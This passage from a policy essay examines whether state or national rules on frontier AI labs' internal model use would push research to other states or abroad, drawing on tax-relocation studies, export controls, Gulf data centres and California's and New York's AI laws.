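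The best evidence on whether research relocates comes from taxes. Wilson (2009), in *Beggar Thy Neighbor?*, studied American states' tax credits for company research from 1981 to 2004. When research became 1 per cent cheaper in a state, companies eventually did about 2.5 per cent more of it there, but they did about 2.5 per cent less in that state when research became 1 per cent cheaper in competing states. Nearly all of one state's gain therefore came from other states, and the national total hardly changed. Wilson couldn't tell whether companies closed laboratories or only spent less in them.

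These figures allow a rough estimate for AI. Light oversight would add about 0.15 per cent to a large lab's computing costs. If a state rule raised the cost of all research there by the same proportion, the state would eventually lose about 0.4 per cent of the lab's research. A 14-day wait on every model might slow research by about 5 per cent. If that had the same effect as a 5 per cent rise in cost, the state would lose about an eighth of the research.

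Researchers also move for tax reasons. Moretti and Wilson (2017), in *The Effect of State Taxes on the Geographical Location of Top Earners*, used the home addresses on American patents from 1976 to 2010 to follow "star" scientists, those in the top 5 per cent by number of patents. When after-tax income in one state rose by 1 per cent relative to another, the net flow of stars towards it eventually rose by 1.8 per cent. Few stars move in any one year, so the number living in a state changes slowly. New York cut its top income tax rate from 7.5 to 6.85 per cent in 2006, which brought in about three more stars a year. Over a decade, that would add 2.6 per cent to the number living there.

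Corporate taxes had a similar effect on scientists' moves between states, partly because companies shifted work between their own sites. If a company could keep 10 per cent more of its profits after a state's tax, roughly the effect of abolishing a 9 per cent tax, that state's share of the company's star scientists rose by 0.7 percentage points. California kept attracting scientists throughout the period despite its high taxes, because companies and colleagues were already there.

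The most useful result for AI policy is Moretti and Wilson's finding that corporate tax had no effect on where star scientists went in states that tax multistate companies based only on their sales in the state. A company could not reduce that tax by moving its scientists, so the tax gave it no reason to move them. Other states take account of how many people a company employs there, so hiring a scientist raises its tax bill.

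### State rules and national rules

An AI law can work like either kind of tax. New York's RAISE Act works much like a sales-only tax, because a lab that moved its researchers to New Jersey would still have to file the reports as long as it offered the model to New Yorkers. A state waiting period that applied only to work done inside the state would be much easier to escape, because the lab could set up its next research team in Texas and let that team use the new model immediately.

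Moving research from California to another state would hurt California's economy and make its rule less effective, but the research would stay in the United States. Such a move therefore wouldn't support the claim that oversight helps China. The risk of such moves is a good reason to make any heavy rule national, or at least to apply it to the whole company instead of one site.

Leaving the country costs more than leaving a state, so estimates from moves between states probably overstate how much research a national rule would drive abroad. Dechezleprêtre and Sato interpret the evidence on factory jobs in the same way. Wilson is less sure this applies to research, because he thinks large multinationals, many of which already have laboratories in several countries, may be able to shift it between countries fairly easily. He leaves open the extent to which they can. How closely a frontier lab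 resembles those companies depends on its chips, staff and investors.

The effect of taxes on relocation is only a rough guide to the effect of compliance duties. A company that moves half its researchers out of a state can save much of the tax on their work, but a quarterly report costs almost as much to write for 500 researchers as for 1,000. Because a partial move saves little of that cost, reporting duties should be less likely than taxes to drive work away. An income tax also reduces scientists' own pay, unlike a duty on their employer.

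A rule could also give companies a stronger reason to relocate than a tax would. A company knows what a tax will cost, but it can't predict how long an approval will take, and an inspector may see its secrets. Wilson's figures come from small changes in cost, so they can't predict the response to an outright ban. Some researchers might leave a lab that regulators kept interrupting, while others might prefer to work where somebody outside the company checks its safety.

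### Do governments undercut or copy each other?

If companies move easily, governments may weaken their rules to attract them, which economists call a race to the bottom. Suppose two states would each gain 10 points from adopting a safety rule, but a state that adopts it alone loses work worth 15 points to its neighbour. That state ends up 5 points worse off than if neither had the rule. Its neighbour gains 15 points, more than the 10 it would get by adopting the rule too. Each state therefore does better without the rule whatever the other does, so neither adopts it and both miss out on 10 points.

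The result reverses if companies would move work worth only 4 points. A state that adopts the rule alone then gains 6, and its neighbour can raise its result from 4 to 10 by adopting the rule too. So a race to the bottom happens only if companies would move in large numbers, or governments believe they would.

Evidence from banking suggests that regulatory arbitrage need not start a race among countries to weaken their rules. Houston and colleagues found that money flowed to countries with weaker rules, and they warn of such a race. But when they compared the activities banks were permitted in 1999 and 2006, most countries had tightened their limits. Governments have other reasons to regulate, and a country that attracts risky banks also has to deal with their failures.

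Even if no company moves, governments can weaken AI rules because they fear a rival such as China. Abiri notes that the Trump administration has also pressed allies to deregulate. Filippo Lancieri, Laura Edelson and Stefan Bechtold apply the theory of arbitrage to AI in *AI Regulation: Competition, Arbitrage & Regulatory Capture* (2025). According to Abiri, they expect global rules to remain largely fragmented, with occasional harmonisation, and warn of a race to the bottom.

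Strict rules can also spread. The political scientist David Vogel called this the "California effect", after the state's car emission standards. Carmakers built cleaner cars to sell in California, and then had less reason to oppose similar standards elsewhere. The ICCT (2017), a research group on clean transport, also describes how other markets later adopt similar vehicle standards.

The legal scholar Anu Bradford uses the term "Brussels effect" for the European Union's influence on how companies behave outside it. Companies may follow EU rules elsewhere even if no other government changes its law, because they may find it cheaper to sell one product that meets the strictest standard than to make several versions. Bradford thinks this requires a large market, a capable regulator and strict rules. She also thinks the rules must apply to something that can't easily leave, such as consumers,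 and that the company must find it impractical or expensive to separate its business in the strict market from the rest.

### Why rules on in-house work travel less well

Rules on products meet Bradford's last two conditions more easily than rules on in-house conduct. A company can move its research elsewhere, at some expense, but it can't move its customers. It can also vary its practices by location more easily for research than for products. A lab with teams in San Francisco and London could observe a 90-day wait in only one of the cities and still give customers the same model. Each extra site that observed the wait would lose research time, so the company would save nothing by following one policy everywhere.

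Some light duties could still spread beyond the jurisdiction that imposes them. A lab that writes a safety framework for California can publish it worldwide at almost no extra cost, and a system that monitors internal models for escapes is probably easier to run across the whole company than at one site. A lab that has done these things for one government has less reason to object when another asks for them.

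Tying a duty to market access, as Wiener proposed in SB 1047, has a precedent in medicine. American drug regulators inspect foreign factories that make medicines for the United States, so a drug company can't avoid their standards by manufacturing in India. The United States could similarly bar a new AI model unless its developer showed it had observed the waiting period wherever it did the research. This would have much less influence on Chinese labs that earn their money at home or release models anyone can download.

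## Could a frontier lab move its internal work?

To escape a rule, a lab could hire its next researchers in another American state, run some of its work in a foreign data centre while its staff stay in the United States, or move the whole company abroad. Hiring in another state is fairly easy, but moving a leading lab abroad would be extremely hard, partly because the American government could obstruct the move at several points.

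### What a lab would have to take with it

Much of the leading labs' computing is already outside California. In November 2025 Anthropic announced $50 billion of data centres, starting in Texas and New York, and it also uses a very large Amazon site in Indiana. OpenAI's best-known site is in Abilene, Texas. Long contracts tie the labs to their suppliers. Fortune reported that Anthropic's securities filing of 2 November 2026 disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. That is about 13 years of revenue at Anthropic's third-quarter pace.

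A lab that left would still owe this money unless it could renegotiate or resell the computing. But researchers in London or Toronto can run experiments on chips in Texas, so a lab could keep using its American data centres after its staff had moved. It would need to replace the data centres only if the rule applied to the chips themselves. Replacing them would be difficult, because the United States controls roughly three-quarters of the world's frontier computing, according to *You Can't Regulate Your Way to AI Sovereignty* (Toma, 2026).

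American law requires a licence to export the most advanced AI chips to any country. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) explains that the Commerce Department enforces the requirement only for certain destinations, and for companies with headquarters or a parent in countries such as China. A lab in London could therefore buy Nvidia chips without a licence in 2026, but only while the department chose not to enforce the requirement there.

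Model weights are physically the easiest part of a lab's internal work to move. A model with two trillion parameters, stored in two bytes each, would take up four terabytes, which a connection of 10 gigabits a second could copy in under an hour. The main obstacle to moving them is legal. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order of 12 June 2026 cut off foreign nationals, including the company's own employees, from its two newest models, so it restricted internal use as well as sales.

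Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) identifies a 2018 export law as the most likely basis for the order. Under that law, the Commerce Department can privately tell a company that it needs a licence for activities that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction. The department had often done this for chip exports to China, but never so broadly. It withdrew the order on 30 June (Digital Policy Alert, 2026).

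The department could try something similar if a lab began moving its best models abroad. This step would hurt the lab more after the move than before, because most of the people it hired in its new country would be foreign nationals. A court might find that the department had exceeded its powers, but even a few weeks without its best model would slow the lab down.

A lab's staff can refuse to move abroad. Many have children in school and partners with jobs, and rival labs nearby would gladly hire those who stay. American researchers would need visas to work abroad. Foreign researchers on H-1B visas, the main American visa for skilled workers, need new paperwork even to transfer to another US city.

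Investors and officials would also have a say. If a company's existing shareholders end up with at least 80 per cent of a new foreign parent, US law generally still taxes that parent as an American company. Bonifacic (2026), in *Anthropic's political problem will get worse before it gets better*, writes that Anthropic's paperwork for going public shows a company "rightly worried about its regulatory future". Moving abroad would give investors a second government to worry about. When California's attorney general accepted OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025, he said the company had committed to stay in the state.

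Losing government customers would matter far less than losing access to American businesses and consumers. A foreign-owned company finds it much harder to get clearance for classified work. But the contracts the Pentagon offered Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI in July 2025 were worth up to $200 million each, which is about 0.3 per cent of Anthropic's annual revenue at its latest pace. Anthropic also had less to lose here because the department had designated it a supply chain risk in February 2026, as Just Security notes.

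### Computing in the Gulf

The best-documented foreign expansion is in the United Arab Emirates. In May 2025 the American and Emirati presidents unveiled plans for a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) describes it as the largest such project outside the United States. Its first phase, Stargate UAE, is a $30 billion, 1-gigawatt cluster whose partners include OpenAI and Oracle. The first 200 megawatts were due in 2026, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026).

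That first instalment equals about 0.4 per cent of the 56 gigawatts of data centre capacity in the United States. The full campus would equal about 9 per cent, though the American total includes data centres that do no AI work, and that total will have grown by the time the campus is complete.

In July 2026 the Commerce Department began allowing eight American companies (Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI) to receive advanced chips in the UAE without a licence. Anthropic isn't on the list but could ask to join, and the department would have 30 days to decide. Two Emirati companies, G42 and Core42, are also approved, but they will have to apply again unless they become American companies by 6 April 2027. A lab that moved its headquarters from San Francisco to Abu Dhabi might therefore lose its exemption, because it might no longer count as American.

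American labs evidently have reasons to be in the Gulf that are unrelated to escaping regulation. Lee (2026), in *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*, reports that OpenAI has signed agreements in Abu Dhabi covering energy, investment and government services, and that funds in the region were discussing a share in a financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion. OpenAI could raise that money without moving its researchers. The American government also encouraged the campus. In return for American technology, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in data centres in the United States.

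Foreign sites carry their own security risks. In March 2026 Iranian attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain, and in April Iran's armed forces warned that Stargate UAE was a potential target. The Straits Times reports that Emirati officials are now likely to spread later phases of the campus around the country and are considering putting some of it underground. A lab might accept these risks to avoid a 90-day wait, but it would be foolish to accept them just to avoid writing a quarterly summary.

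### Do other governments offer lighter rules?

Some countries try to attract AI companies with light rules, but those rules have little to do with internal use. Japan passed an AI law in May 2025 that sets no penalties for companies, and its government wants Japan to be the world's most AI-friendly country. In October 2025, Britain proposed temporarily relaxing some rules for companies testing AI products. American labs face no federal waiting period or approval requirement for in-house research, so these countries currently have no heavy rule to undercut.

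After the June order, Austrian politicians wrote to the EU suggesting that it offer Anthropic a "new home", according to Knudsen (2026) in *USA åpner opp for Anthropic igjen*. Knudsen questions whether this was realistic. Toma says the proposal presented the rule of law and predictable regulation as advantages. The EU AI Act probably covers internal use, so Anthropic would have exchanged an unpredictable government for a stricter law. Anthropic hasn't moved, and Toma doubts that moving would have protected it, since Washington could still pressure a European lab through its chips or cloud computing.

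By June 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI were also racing to take more space in London, according to Constantin (2026), in *US AI giants are flocking to London. Here's why*. A foreign office makes a partial move easier because the lab already has managers, payroll and visa sponsorship there.

### What could make moving easier?

AI agents could reduce the number of people who have to move. If agents could do nine-tenths of the work of a lab's 1,000 researchers, the lab might need to persuade only 100 people to go abroad. But agents need chips to run, so the lab would depend more on its computing. As long as the United States controls most advanced chips, automation might not make leaving much easier.

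Remote access helps a lab avoid the rule only if the rule doesn't cover remote users. For example, a law that covered only researchers in the United States would let a lab's London staff use American chips freely.

A waiting period would be especially easy to avoid if it applied only to computers in the United States. Training a frontier model takes an enormous cluster, but a lab could probably let a few hundred researchers use the finished model on a much smaller one. It could run the new model in Abu Dhabi, ask it to design experiments and write code, and carry out the experiments in Texas. The restricted model would be improving its successor in the United States without ever running there.

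New labs starting abroad might be a bigger problem than existing labs moving there. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and within about five years it was one of the world's leading labs. If they had founded it in London to avoid regulation, the United States would have lost a top lab without any company moving. Nobody would have recorded the loss as an effect of regulation, because a lab founded abroad looks like any other foreign start-up.

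Founders can choose a country before they have contracts, offices or hundreds of employees, but strict regulation doesn't necessarily deter them. In 2023, former Meta and Google DeepMind researchers started Mistral in Paris while the EU was still writing its AI Act. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, also chose Paris for his new company, AMI Labs. Both cases suggest colleagues and personal ties can matter more than the rules. However, neither company has caught up with the American leaders, and private investment in AI is nearly ten times as large in the United States as in the EU, according to Toma. A lab founded in London or Paris would weaken the American lead without necessarily helping China.

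### What the duty attaches to

A legislator can tie a duty to a company's headquarters, its staff, its computing or its sales. Each choice leaves a different exit open.

| What the duty attaches to | Example | How a lab could escape |
|---|---|---|
| Headquarters or parent company | American licences for chips bought by Chinese companies | Start or move the company elsewhere |
| Staff | A waiting period for researchers in California | Hire in another state or country |
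| Computing | A cap on research chips in the United States | Rent chips abroad |
| Sales | A ban on selling models whose developers ignored a waiting period | Give up the market, or never sell the model |
| Development, sale or operation | New York's RAISE Act | Do all three elsewhere |

The chip rules show how a government can restrict a company even when it operates abroad. Mondaq (2026) reports Commerce Department guidance that a company with its headquarters or parent in China needs a licence even if its data centre is in Singapore, the UAE or Malaysia. But a Chinese lab can still rent computing power from a non-Chinese owner, as Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly have in Southeast Asia.

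California's SB 53 applies to frontier developers wherever they train their models. The act defines a frontier developer as a "person" who has trained, or started to train, a frontier model, and DLA Piper (2025) notes that it does not mention activity within California. Moving servers to Nevada would therefore not exempt a lab. A lab that left California but kept its customers there would probably still be covered. The state would have a much weaker claim over a lab with no staff, offices or customers in California, because the US Constitution limits how far one state can regulate business in another.

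A lab might instead have a foreign subsidiary train the model, then argue that the subsidiary is the developer and the California parent is only a user. SB 53 counts affiliates' revenue, but it doesn't explicitly treat a parent as the developer of a subsidiary's model. A court might disregard this arrangement, and legislators could settle the question by making the whole corporate group responsible.

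New York's law, by contrast, covers only models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state, according to the amended text in New York State Senate's *S. 8828*. Moving servers out of New York therefore wouldn't end a lab's duty for a model it sold there. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Pozza, Scott and White (2026).

But that limit leaves a gap for models that a lab never releases. Suppose a lab trains a model in Texas and lets only its staff in San Francisco use it. On a plain reading, New York's act would not apply to that model, even if the lab sold other models in the state. The act would apply if a researcher in Manhattan helped to develop the model, or if part of it ran on a server in New York. DWT describes the act as covering developers who make their models available in New York, which could exclude even more in-house work. A lab could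 therefore end its New York duty for an unreleased model by moving servers out of the state, if nobody there was working on the model. It would gain very little, because California requires almost the same summary.

### One national rule or many state rules?

Congress can stop labs from escaping a heavy rule by moving to another state. It can also attach conditions to the export of chips and models, which states can't. State rules are more vulnerable in court. MultiState thinks New York's explicit territorial limit could help its act survive a challenge under the dormant Commerce Clause doctrine, which stops states from unduly burdening trade with other states. California's act has no such limit. A state waiting period that slowed research across the country would probably face a stronger challenge than the reporting duties in either law.

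Congress has considered both strict and light regulation of AI companies. In September 2026, Senate negotiators wanted to let the government block unsafe models, impose a duty of care on AI companies, and override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). A bipartisan House draft from Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte would override state laws for three years (Roll Call, 2026, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*). A safety group objected that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

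A national law is an improvement only if it covers internal use. SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it, so a federal law covering only releases could end California's quarterly summaries without replacing them. Making light duties national is less urgent, because labs have little reason to move to avoid them. Congress could set a national minimum and leave the state reports in place until federal reports were at least as useful.

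### Which moves could each kind of rule cause?

The fines give a lab little reason to move to escape a light duty. California can fine a lab up to $1 million per violation, and New York up to $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for each later one. If a lab refused to send each state the four summaries due each year, and each missing summary counted as one violation, it would risk $14 million in fines in the first year. Refusing could also damage its reputation and weaken its position in later lawsuits, but moving would cost far more than the fines.

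| Move | Could a light duty cause it? | Could a heavy rule cause it? |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring in another state | A few posts at most | Yes, if the rule covers only one state |
| Running some work in a foreign data centre | Possibly, to keep secrets from embedded evaluators | Yes, if the rule covers only American computing |
| Founding a new lab abroad | Very unlikely | Yes, if founders and investors expect the lab to reach the frontier |
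| Taking the whole company abroad | No | Only if the rule seemed likely to last for years and the lab could secure chips elsewhere |

Of the light measures, embedded evaluators are the most likely to affect where a lab works. A company worried about leaks might run its most sensitive experiments at a site they couldn't enter. A law could prevent this by giving the evaluators access to the company's models and records everywhere.

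If a national waiting period covered the whole corporate group, a lab could not avoid it by opening an office in Texas or renting chips in Abu Dhabi. It would have to move its headquarters, staff and models out of American jurisdiction, and if the rule also covered sales, it would have to give up its American customers. Some founders might start their next company in London instead, but a lab with hundreds of billions of dollars in computing commitments would find it much easier to lobby against the rule than to leave.
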